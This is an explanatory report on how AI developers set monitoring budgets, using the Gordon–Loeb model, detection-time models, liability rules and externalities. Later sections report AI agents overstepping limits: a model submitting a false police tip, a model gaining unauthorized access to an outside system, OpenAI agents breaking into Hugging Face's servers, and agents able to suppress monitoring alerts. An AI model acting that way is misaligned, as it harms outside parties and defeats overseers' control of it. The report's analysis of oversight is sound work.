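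The budget on this curve can also jump. If a smaller private loss reduced the expected loss to $180 million, the best budget would be about $133 million, or 74% of the expected loss. At an expected loss of $170 million, the best budget would be zero. Small changes in a fine or a court ruling could therefore start or end a whole programme, while on the original curves they would only change the budget slightly. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, report that Hausken's curves also differ in whether spending changes smoothly or jumps.

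### Attackers who react, and equipment that lasts

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, although real attackers choose their targets. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the firm spends first, and an attacker then sees how secure the system is and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a successful attack brings a gain of *G*. The chance that at least one of *y* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*.

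More security may at first provoke more attempts, because the attacker needs more of them to get through. Eventually further attempts aren't worth their cost, and the attacker gives up altogether once *s* falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*). In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, an attempt costs $3,500 and success is worth $70,000, so the attacker stops when an attempt's chance of success falls below about 4.9%. Ebel and Mitra call what the defender must spend to reach this point the price of deterrence.

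The firm's best choice is then to spend enough to deter the attacker, to spend a moderate amount, or to spend nothing. The best choice can switch abruptly between these as the firm's initial vulnerability changes. The best budget can approach the full loss from a breach, because a persistent attacker makes a breach of an undefended system almost certain. Ebel and Mitra conclude that budgets set with the Gordon–Loeb model are generally too small.

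This objection is stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents. Criminals who use a model to write malicious software, or try to steal the model itself, can judge how hard an attack would be and move to an easier target. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, such as a model deleting a customer's files by mistake. A forecaster could treat the two kinds of incident separately and use the original formula for accidents. Deterring an attack may also be worth less to society than to the developer, if the attacker goes to a rival instead.

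Attacks also tend to come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, built a version of the Gordon-Loeb model in which each attack temporarily raises the likelihood of more. With their settings, the extra danger halves in about 17 days. The best policy is to raise spending when attacks arrive and let it fall afterwards, and in their simulations this consistently did better than any constant rate of spending. The budget of a developer that followed this policy would depend partly on the year's incidents, which nobody can forecast at the start of the year.

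Krutilla and colleagues make a different correction, for how long spending lasts. They point out that the original formula suits spending that loses all its value within a year, while software, equipment and training usually last longer. In their version, the firm builds up a stock of protection and pays a yearly cost for it, which is depreciation plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. They suggest this cost might be 13% to 53% of the stock's value. With the same α and β, the invented developer would hold $103 million to $228 million of protection, at a yearly cost of $30 million to $55 million. It would pay less than the original $69 million a year and be safer, with a remaining probability of 1.6% to 3.3%.

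This correction is probably small for continuous monitoring. Developers use up the computing for traffic checks as they run them, and salaries pay for one year's work. Those two items made up 86% of the invented developer's spending in the earlier breakdown. The correction matters more for tools that last longer, such as a classifier that the developer trains once and uses for several years.

### How spending grows with the loss

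When α*vL* is large, the 1 that the formula subtracts hardly matters, and the best budget is roughly

*z*∗ ≈ (β*vL*)^(1/(1+β)) × α^(−β/(1+β))

Spending therefore grows as the loss raised to the power 1/(1+β). With β = 1 this is a square root, so a loss four times as large roughly doubles spending. With β = 2, the same change multiplies spending by about 1.6, and with β = 3, by about 1.4.

The invented developer is small enough that the subtraction matters a little. If its private loss rose from $2 billion to $8 billion, its best budget would rise by a factor of 2.3, from $69 million to $159 million. A 10% increase in the loss would raise the budget by about 6%. This rule gives the change in the budget when a court or legislature makes a developer pay for more of the harm, or when the calculation includes losses that fall on others.

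The square root also makes the forecast less sensitive to bad inputs. The rough ranges for the invented developer's probability and private loss gave an expected private loss of between $100 million and $1.2 billion. The best budgets for those losses are $25 million and $135 million, so when the expected loss is twelve times as large, the best budget is only about five and a half times as large.

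The square-root rule applies when only the cost of an incident changes. A developer with four times the traffic probably can't halve its risk with the same $20 million. If halving the risk now costs $80 million, and the expected loss is also four times as large, α*vL* is still 20 and the best budget is exactly four times as large, at $278 million. A forecaster should therefore scale the monitoring budget roughly in proportion when the whole business grows.

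### Finding the inputs for an AI system

In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, the firm divides its data into sets and estimates the size and probability of a loss for each. It then increases spending on each set by $1 million at a time, until another million would reduce the expected loss by less than $1 million. In the guide's example, a set with a 20% chance of a $100 million loss has an expected loss of $20 million. The first million spent reduces this by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by exactly $1 million, so the firm stops there.

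An AI developer could use kinds of incident instead of sets of data, with separate rows for cyberattacks, privacy leaks and damage by agents, for example. Splitting the invented developer's risk into four equal parts, each costing $20 million to halve, raises the best total spending from $69 million to $99 million. Separate rows make sense when each danger needs its own tools, but one row is better when the same filters and staff deal with all of them. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they did not model a single investment that protects several things.

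**The loss, *L*,** is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate. The guide includes the cost of finding and repairing the breach, lost revenue from damage to the firm's reputation, and successful lawsuits. A developer can work out much of this from its own contracts and sales. An outsider has to rely on public accounts, maximum legal fines and past settlements. The estimate is least reliable for very large losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from the model because a firm facing ruin would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

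**The probability, *v*.** Ordinary data breaches at least have a public record. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando (2024) used a list of American breaches compiled by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. From incidents between 2010 and 2019, they estimated that a business has about a 9% chance of at least one breach in a year, and that about two thirds of breaches are malicious. Even this list omits breaches that nobody made public, and it counts lost records instead of dollars, so they had to estimate dollar losses with a formula from other research.

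There is far less data on AI developers. Suppose that two out of ten developers had a serious incident last year. The estimated annual risk would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%, and the best budget for the invented developer would range from about $12 million to $129 million. More years of data would not help, because the models and their users change too much.

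Estimating *v* is also difficult because it is the probability without monitoring, and every major developer already does some. Observers see only *S*, the probability that remains, so they can't work out *v* from the record without first knowing how well monitoring works. For example, if a developer spends $100 million on monitoring and has a 5% yearly rate of incidents, then with β = 1 its unmonitored rate would be 30% if α is 0.05, but only 10% if α is 0.01.

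No real data support values for the effectiveness parameters, α and β. Willemson wrote that there is no reason to assume either of the original curves matches any real situation, and fifteen years later Krutilla and colleagues called for realistic parameter values. *Investing in Cybersecurity* says there is "no absolute procedure" for finding out how productive spending is. Callegaro and colleagues calibrated α on synthetic data, and set the number of attacks at about 60 a year because they had no reliable estimates for a single organisation.

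A forecaster can't take α from these papers either, because α depends on the size of the firm. The following values come from the papers' examples, converted to $ millions and applied to the invented developer with β = 1.

| Source of α | α, per $ million | Best budget for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Callegaro and colleagues | 100 | $2 million |
| Gordon and Loeb | 10 | $6 million |
| *Investing in Cybersecurity* | 1 | $19 million |
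| Assumption in this example | 0.05 | $69 million |

The papers' examples cover losses from $10,000 to $100 million per breach. A value of 100 means that spending $10,000 a year halves the risk, which might be true of a small office but can't be for a company that handles a trillion exchanges.

A developer could measure effectiveness by planting test attacks in its own traffic and recording how many it stops at different levels of monitoring. If $20 million of monitoring stopped half of them and $60 million stopped three quarters, the results would fit β = 1 and α = 0.05. A third level of spending would begin to show whether the curve is S-shaped. The test would include only the kinds of attack its designers thought of, so the results would probably make monitoring look better than it is. But even a rough measurement would narrow the forecast considerably. If a developer could place α between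 0.02 and 0.1, its best budget would be between $53 million and $91 million.

Even with good inputs, the result would be an average over many possible years. At the private optimum, the invented developer still has a 4.5% chance each year of losing $2 billion. Carfora and Orlando argue that a sound decision requires more than maximising the expected net benefit, and they add measures based on the loss in a very bad year. A developer with plenty of cash might accept the remaining risk, but one that depends on investors' confidence might spend well over $69 million to reduce it. Gordon and Loeb agree that the best budget rises as a firm becomes more averse to risk.

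## Adjusting for what monitoring does: faster detection and unwelcome knowledge

Gordon and Loeb treated security spending as prevention, with each dollar lowering the probability of an incident. Much of a monitoring budget instead pays for ending incidents sooner. When an investigator catches a customer using a model to write malicious software, the misuse may have started weeks earlier. Monitoring also leaves a record of its findings, which can cost the developer money in court.

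### A model of detection time

The following model is a simple illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Its letters have new meanings:

- *m* is the share of traffic that the developer checks.
- *k* is the yearly cost of checking all of it.
- λ is the number of incidents a year.
- *c* is the private loss for each day that an incident runs undetected.
- *r* is the daily detection rate at full coverage. If *r* is 0.2, an incident lasts five days on average.

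If the developer checks a random share of traffic, the detection rate falls to *m* × *r* and the average incident lasts 1/(*mr*) days. The developer's yearly cost is what it spends on checks plus what it loses before detection:

*km* + λ*c*/(*mr*)

This is lowest where *k* = λ*c*/(*m*²*r*), which gives the best coverage:

*m*∗ = √(λ*c*/(*kr*))

Suppose full coverage costs $100 million a year, four times as much as the fast check in the earlier breakdown. With four incidents a year, a loss of $3 million a day and a detection rate of 0.2, the best coverage is √(12/20), or 77%. The developer then spends about $77 million a year on checks and loses another $77 million to incidents it hasn't yet found. In this model, the two amounts are always equal at the optimum. So a developer that loses far more to undetected incidents than it spends on finding them would benefit from checking more, unless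 it already checks everything.

| Change to the example | Best coverage | Yearly spending | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $77 million | 6.5 days |
| Two incidents a year | 55% | $55 million | 9.1 days |
| Loss of $1 million a day | 45% | $45 million | 11.2 days |
| Loss of $10 million a day | 100% | $100 million | 5 days |
| Detection rate of 0.05 | 100% | $100 million | 20 days |
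| Detection rate of 0.8 | 39% | $39 million | 3.2 days |
| Full coverage costs $400 million | 39% | $155 million | 12.9 days |

As in the Gordon–Loeb model, better technology can reduce spending. If the cost of full coverage fell from $400 million to $100 million, the developer would check twice as much traffic for half the money. Once the developer checks everything, larger losses no longer raise spending on coverage. The developer can then shorten incidents only by buying a better check.

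### Discovery by outsiders and damage that grows

Customers, victims or researchers eventually notice many incidents even without monitoring, but the model so far assumes that unmonitored incidents last forever. If *b* is the daily chance that an outsider finds an incident, the best coverage falls by *b*/*r*. With *b* at 3%, an unmonitored incident lasts 33 days on average and costs $100 million. Four such incidents a year cost $400 million, which equals the invented developer's expected private loss in the Gordon–Loeb calculation. The developer's best coverage is now 62%, which would cost $62 million, close to the $69 million from the earlier formula.

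The results are close because this version has the same form as the Gordon–Loeb power curve with β = 1. The remaining loss is $400 million divided by (1 + *rm*/*b*), and spending is *km*, so

α = *r*/(*bk*)

In the example, α is 0.067 per $ million, so spending $15 million halves the loss. The developer can therefore also estimate effectiveness from the cost of its checks and its incident log, which shows how long problems ran before its own staff or outsiders found them. The log leaves out incidents that nobody found, so it probably overstates how quickly outsiders notice problems.

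The best coverage also depends on when the damage occurs. If the daily loss grows at a rate *g*, the best coverage rises by *g*/*r*. Growth of 5% a day would raise it from 62% to 87%. But if an agent does all its damage in the first minute, such as by deleting a customer's database, finding out sooner saves little. Only a check that acts before the agent does would help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for Anthropic's own tests that detects attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. A forecaster should treat spending on checks like this as prevention.

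### How long detection takes in practice

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

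At $3 million a day, a 72-day delay would cost $216 million. The real loss was probably very small, because the police department flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of behaviour with minimal real-world impact. A developer can spend sensibly and still have a long delay if it concentrates its checks where it expects the most damage. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", and if a detective had followed up the tip, much of the harm would have fallen on people outside the company.

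Another incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included this one. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the first stage flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious as these four.

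The January incident stayed hidden because of a gap in coverage, so a more accurate check of the original 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have found it. Both cases happened in Anthropic's own testing and internal work, where no customer was watching. If outsiders are less likely to notice incidents there, a developer has more reason to pay for its own checks.

### The case for waiting

A developer can also postpone spending until it knows more about the danger. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued for this in 2003, and *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues, 2015) returns to their example. A company can pay $1 million, which it can't get back, to hire security consultants for the year. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know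 which.

- **Hire now:** the expected savings are $1.44 million, or $440,000 after the fee.
- **Wait a month:** the company hires only if the savings are high. It then gains 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million. The chance of this is 50%, so waiting is worth $600,000.

Waiting is better by $160,000 on average. It avoids a 50% chance of wasting $520,000 but adds a 50% chance of losing one month's savings of $200,000.

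Better information can lead the company to spend sooner. Suppose other companies share data that predict the level of savings with 85% accuracy. The company can then hire at once if the data predict high savings and wait if they don't, which raises the expected gain to $646,000.

Waiting is more valuable when the money would be hard to recover. A developer can switch off a traffic check on any day, so it gains little by delaying one. Money committed to an audit contract lasting several years is harder to recover, like the consultants' fee. For such items, firms may wait until an incident forces the decision. Gordon and colleagues note that the retailer Target brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology after discovering a major breach in December 2013.

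*The iterated weakest link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) gives a different reason for waiting. In its model, an attacker returns repeatedly and each time uses the weakness that is cheapest to exploit, but the defender doesn't know which one that is. Fixing everything at the start would waste money on weaknesses that nobody would have attacked, so it can be better to let each attack reveal what needs fixing. Böhme and Moore conclude that it may be worth reconsidering whether security practices that look lax really are.

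Suppose a system has ten weaknesses that cost $10 million each to fix, and attackers would exploit only three of them. Fixing all ten costs $100 million. If each attack costs $8 million, waiting for the three attacks and then fixing those three weaknesses costs $54 million. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include pre-release work that reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses. If $15 million of testing identified those three before any attack in this example, the total would fall to $45 million. Part of a monitoring budget pays for this kind of knowledge, so even a developer that could tolerate waiting for attacks may want to pay for re-testing.

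### When the first incident may be very large

Waiting pays off in these examples because the losses during the wait are small. With ten weaknesses, it stops paying off once an attack costs more than about $23 million. At the invented developer's $2 billion per incident, three attacks and repairs would cost about $6 billion. In the consultants' example, a 1% chance of a preventable $16 million loss during the month of waiting would cancel the $160,000 advantage.

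A developer also learns very little about rare events by waiting. Suppose it thinks its yearly chance of a serious incident is either 10% or 30%, with both equally likely. After a full year without an incident, the probability it assigns to the 30% figure should fall only from 50% to 44%. With the earlier inputs, a year without monitoring costs the invented developer $241 million more on average than a year at its best budget, which is a lot to pay for so little information.

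A developer might still delay spending on monitoring if it expected small failures to come before large ones. The false police tip was a small failure that exposed a gap in the model's instructions and did little harm. But a small failure gives useful warning only if somebody notices it and the large one would have a similar cause. A developer that plans to learn from its early failures therefore needs enough monitoring to find them. A forecaster should assume little deliberate delay for most of the monitoring budget, and allow for it mainly in long contracts and specially built systems.

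### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Finding a problem can increase what a developer has to pay. Internal records that show managers knew about a fault may help a victim prove negligence. People who would never have traced the harm to the developer may now be able to sue, and the law may require a report. Searching pays only if

*p* × avoided loss > search cost + *p* × extra liability

where *p* is the probability that the search finds a serious problem. Suppose *p* is 10%, finding the problem would avoid a loss of $50 million, the search costs $2 million, and knowledge brings $35 million of extra liability. The expected benefit is $5 million and the expected cost is $5.5 million, so the developer doesn't search.

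Without the extra liability, the same search would be worth $3 million to the developer. It would be worth at least that much to society with or without the liability, because damages only move money from the developer to its victims. The developer wouldn't search if the extra liability were above $30 million. Above $50 million, it wouldn't search even if searching were free.

The same effect reduces coverage in the detection model. Suppose the developer pays an extra $35 million for each incident that its own staff find before outsiders do. Each day of delay then brings a 3% chance that an outsider finds the problem first and the developer avoids that cost. That chance is worth $1.05 million a day, so the effective daily loss falls from $3 million to $1.95 million. The best coverage falls from 62% to 47%, and spending from $62 million to $47 million. If the extra liability reached about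 $96 million per incident, the developer would stop monitoring.

Steven Shavell's 1992 article "Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk" shows that the size of the extra liability depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes, so it has good reason to look for risks. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so ignorance can protect it if courts judge that care by what it knew. Courts can remove this advantage by asking what the company should have found out, but they then have to decide how much searching was reasonable, which is difficult when experts disagree about how often to re-test a model.

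Strict liability doesn't solve the problem if victims can't identify who harmed them. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, so the company might have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent. It still searched its records, notified the police and published an account. Developers evidently have other reasons to look, perhaps including pressure from regulators and customers or a concern for safety. Some developers may not follow the inequality, and a forecaster can't use one company's disclosures to learn about searches that others decided not to make.

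A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell later studied companies that can choose whether to investigate the risks of their products. They found that companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what a company knows, but the company may know less. Under strict liability, voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same result, because the company pays for the harm either way.

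### When liability makes the deployer check

The law can also make the deployer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares this with making the developer pay. In its model, the deployer corresponds to the "operator", an expert such as a doctor or lawyer who asks an AI system whether to take a risky action. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident but false answer. The deployer can pay to check the answer, but the check doesn't catch every hallucination.

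The action is worth *V* to the deployer. With probability *q* it does harm, which costs a third party *H* and costs the deployer *d* in reputation. Let *B* be the expected cost to the deployer of acting without advice. If the deployer is liable, *B* = *q*(*H* + *d*). If the developer is liable for harm that follows from the system's advice, *B* is only *qd*. When *B* is greater than *V*, checking can be worthwhile if

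*h*/*w* ≥ *B* / [*V*(*B* − *V*)]

where *h* is the chance that a check exposes a hallucination and *w* is what the check costs.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *h* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.2. If the deployer is liable, *B* is 7.2. The left-hand side is then 4 and the right-hand side is 0.56, so checking is worthwhile. If the developer is liable, *B* is 1.2, which is less than the value of the action, so the deployer follows every favourable answer without checking it.

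Even a liable deployer doesn't always check. With these numbers, it checks favourable answers only if the system's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range the system isn't worth using, and above it hallucinations are too rare to justify the cost of checking. The deployer also skips the check if it is too expensive, if it catches too little, or if the action is fairly safe to begin with, which here means a probability of harm below 17%.

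A drawback of making the deployer liable is that, in the model, a developer free of liability invests nothing in accuracy, because customers can't observe its investment. A liable developer does invest, but less if it expects deployers to check. In the example, a small improvement in accuracy benefits the developer only a fifth as much when deployers check, because they catch 80% of hallucinations anyway.

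Deployer liability can therefore produce more total value only when it leads to checking that is worth the cost. In the example, this happens when the technology's starting reliability is between about 14% and 65%. Above 65%, developer liability is better because further improvements in accuracy are worth more than the checks. The best rule could change as models improve.

A deployer that cares strongly about its reputation may check even when the developer is liable, and sometimes more than is efficient. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the deployer escapes liability by checking. This rule produces more checks, but some are wasteful. If courts can't see what a check found, a deployer with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay.

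The model is purely theoretical, with a single developer and with parties that can always pay damages in full. Even so, a forecaster could easily mistake a rise in total monitoring for a rise in developers' spending. Deployers pay for their own checks, so a law that made them liable could increase total monitoring while reducing what developers spend. The effect on developers would also depend on whether the developer's accuracy was public. If it were, deployers would pay more for a more accurate AI system, and in the model deployer liability would then lead to efficient choices by both sides.

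## Removing the losses that fall on others

The invented developer's best monitoring budget, $69 million a year, depends only on its private loss of $2 billion per incident, not on the other $6 billion of harm that falls on others. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much the developer will pay for each kind of harm.

### Dividing up the harm from one incident

The table below divides the losses from the invented developer's incident between the developer and everyone else. Amounts are illustrative and in $ billions, and a minus sign marks money received.

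| Item | Developer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | 0.2 | 0 |
| Profit lost when customers leave | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Refunds | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Damages and settlements | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fines | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Harm to users and deployers | 0 | 3.3 |
| Harm to strangers | 0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Refunds, damages and fines only transfer money, so the total stays at $8 billion. A forecaster who added them to the harm they compensate would count the same loss twice. Lost business is also partly a transfer, because rivals earn the profit from customers who switch to them. Other people suffer $7.3 billion of harm before any payments, and the developer pays for $0.9 billion of it (12%) through refunds, damages and fines.

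Damages are hard to predict because victims have to sue and win. Suppose the strangers, who suffer $4 billion of harm, have a 10% chance of winning half of it after three years. At a discount rate of 10%, the developer should count

$4 billion × 10% × 50% / 1.1³ ≈ $150 million

or less than 4% of the harm.

If courts doubled the damages in the table to $1 billion, the private loss would rise to $2.5 billion and the external loss would fall to $5.5 billion. The private optimum would rise from $69 million to $80 million. The social optimum would stay the same, because the total harm is still $8 billion.

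### External loss in the Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added other people's losses to the Gordon–Loeb model in a 2015 article, "Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms". They kept the curve *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability that remains after spending *z*, but counted the external loss *L*ₑ as well as the private loss *L*ₚ. The net benefit to society is

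[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × (*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) − *z*

and spending is best when the last dollar saves everyone together exactly one dollar.

For the invented developer, the expected total loss is $1.6 billion a year. With α = 0.05 per $ million and β = 1, the social optimum is

(√(0.05 × 1,600) − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $159 million a year

The developer's $69 million is 44% of that. Spending another $90 million would lower the yearly probability of an incident from 4.5% to 2.2%, saving other people about $134 million a year and the developer about $45 million. The developer would lose money by spending it, even though the total savings would be about twice the cost.

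The gap also depends on how well monitoring works.

| α, per $ million | Private optimum | Social optimum | Private as a share of social |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | zero | $400 million | 0% |
| 0.005 | $83 million | $366 million | 23% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $300 million | 33% |
| 0.05 | $69 million | $159 million | 44% |
| 0.2 | $40 million | $84 million | 47% |

Developers underinvest most, relative to what would be best for society, when monitoring is least effective. If a new danger appears and the tools for detecting it are still poor, a developer may have no private reason to spend anything, while society would want it to spend hundreds of millions.

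The 37% ceiling now applies to the total expected loss, so counting the external loss raises it from $147 million to $589 million. The best budget can increase by more than 37% of the expected external loss. With α = 0.0025 and an external loss of $2 billion, it rises from zero to $166 million, which is 41% of the expected external loss of $400 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that externalities increase the best budget by at most 37% of the expected external loss, but that limit is correct only for the increase in the ceiling.

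### Harm too large for the developer to pay

Even if courts held developers liable for all the harm they caused, some developers couldn't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this affects a firm's incentives. A firm is judgment-proof if the damages it owes exceed its assets. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

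Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so it counts only $10 million a year as its own expected loss.

This can remove the incentive to spend. With the same α and β as before, society would want the developer to spend about $12 million a year on preventing this accident. But the first dollar would save the developer only 50 cents, so it would do best by spending nothing. The first dollar would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $200 billion in assets.

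Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the developer has $131 billion and courts treat $12 million a year as proper care. Without that care, the developer would expect to pay $13.1 million in damages. It would spend the $12 million to avoid them under negligence, but would still spend nothing under strict liability.

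Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz. It also has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, so if it failed, its suppliers might compete with victims for the money.

A developer's cash affects how much victims could collect, but its owners could lose the company's entire market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. If an accident that did $500 billion of harm destroyed the company, its owners would lose more than that, so they would have good reason to take the full harm into account. The judgment-proof problem is therefore probably most serious for developers with a low market value and for accidents that would cost trillions of dollars.

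Two later papers qualify Shavell's results. Shavell treated care as effort that costs no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Monitoring costs money, but this correction should be tiny in the example, because spending $12 million barely changes what a company with $131 billion could pay its victims. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, found that some risk-averse parties who can't pay in full spend more on care than some who can, so a poorer developer won't necessarily monitor less.

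Shavell also warns that judgment-proof firms take on too many risky activities. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. An AI developer might similarly release a model it should have held back, and a forecaster couldn't detect that mistake from the developer's monitoring budget.

### When safety depends on other companies

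A developer's incentive to spend also depends on how careful other companies are. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines. Each can screen the bags it checks in, but not the bags that passengers transfer from the other airline. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185.

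| Expected cost to an airline | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does better by screening if the other screens, and by not screening if the other doesn't. They can therefore get stuck without screening, although each would save 95 if both screened.

Computer networks are a worse case, because a bomb explodes only once but a virus can spread from one machine to all the others. If the probabilities and loss are the same and nobody else is protected, an owner would pay at most 180 for protection in a network of two machines. That maximum falls to 77 in a network of ten and to about 1 in a network of fifty.

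One developer's accident could harm the others by frightening customers or prompting hurried laws. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a rival's accident costs the invented developer $2 billion, and that an accident of its own in the same year would add nothing to the loss. Its monitoring would then be useful in only 80% of years, and its best budget would fall from $69 million to $60 million. Leaving out the external loss has a much larger effect on the budget.

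Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which several parties' work can combine, using the walls of a city:

- **Total effort:** everyone builds the same wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and attackers come over the lowest part.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

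When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort) or on the highest single effort (best shot), the party with the most to gain per dollar of cost does all the work and the others free-ride. The party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone when safety depends on the lowest effort (weakest link), because nobody benefits from doing more than that party does.

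When many deployers share one AI model, faults in the model itself are total effort or best shot cases, because whoever finds a fault can help protect all the deployers. The developer is usually best placed to look because it can see traffic from many customers and change the model. Suppose a large deployer would lose $500 million in an incident and, acting alone, would spend $25 million a year on checks. If the developer already spends $69 million, the deployer's first dollar would reduce its expected losses by only 25 cents, so it spends nothing.

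Under total effort, a law that forced the deployer to spend $20 million would let the developer cut its own budget by $20 million. In practice the developer would cut less, because deployers also check things only they can see, such as their own data and tools. In a thesis, Lentso (2025) finds similar free-riding in a version of the Gordon–Loeb model in which two firms' security is additively linked.

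Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a criminal whom one developer blocks can try another developer's model, or download one and run it privately. Extra spending by the most careful developer may therefore do little to protect the public, although it keeps that developer's own model out of the crime. Varian shows that weakest-link problems needn't cause underinvestment if the parties are identical. But AI developers differ a great deal, and the result leaves out harm to third parties.

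### How external losses become private

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so part of the harm fell on another company. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety are deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

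Giving up profits differs from paying damages because the amount depends on what OpenAI gained, not on what Hugging Face lost, so it could be much larger or smaller than the harm. A court order could change a forecast more directly by requiring monitoring well beyond the private optimum. Monitoring is part of the case. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes Bonta accusing OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users.

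OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its work since the break-in, including stronger safeguards and detailed public reports. OpenAI will have paid for much of that work whatever the court decides, so that spending belongs in the private loss.

Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This shows how looking for problems can add to a developer's legal risk. Anthropic similarly warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

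Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition of states demanding transparency about the break-in (Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). These actions make it more likely that developers will pay for harm to others. But until a court rules or the parties settle, a forecaster has to multiply the amount of each claim by a guess at its chance of success.

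Anthropic has already agreed to pay outsiders $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover, according to the filing described by Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company paid a $450 million instalment on August 19, 2026, and another is due by September 25, 2027, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The settlement equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but less than 5% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

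The settlement shows that external losses can become private, but a forecaster shouldn't count it as a loss that monitoring prevents, because it concerned how Anthropic obtained books for training. Monitoring a released model would not have changed that.

Copyright holders can also be unusually well placed to recover money. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is about $150,000 per song. They are seeking statutory damages, which the law sets within a range for each work, so an award could exceed what the publishers lost. People who can't trace their harm to a developer may get nothing.

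Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain claims, with no limit on the amount. These could shift a customer's entire loss to Anthropic, but only if the contract covers that kind of claim. They don't help strangers who never make a claim. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the harm from the largest accidents.

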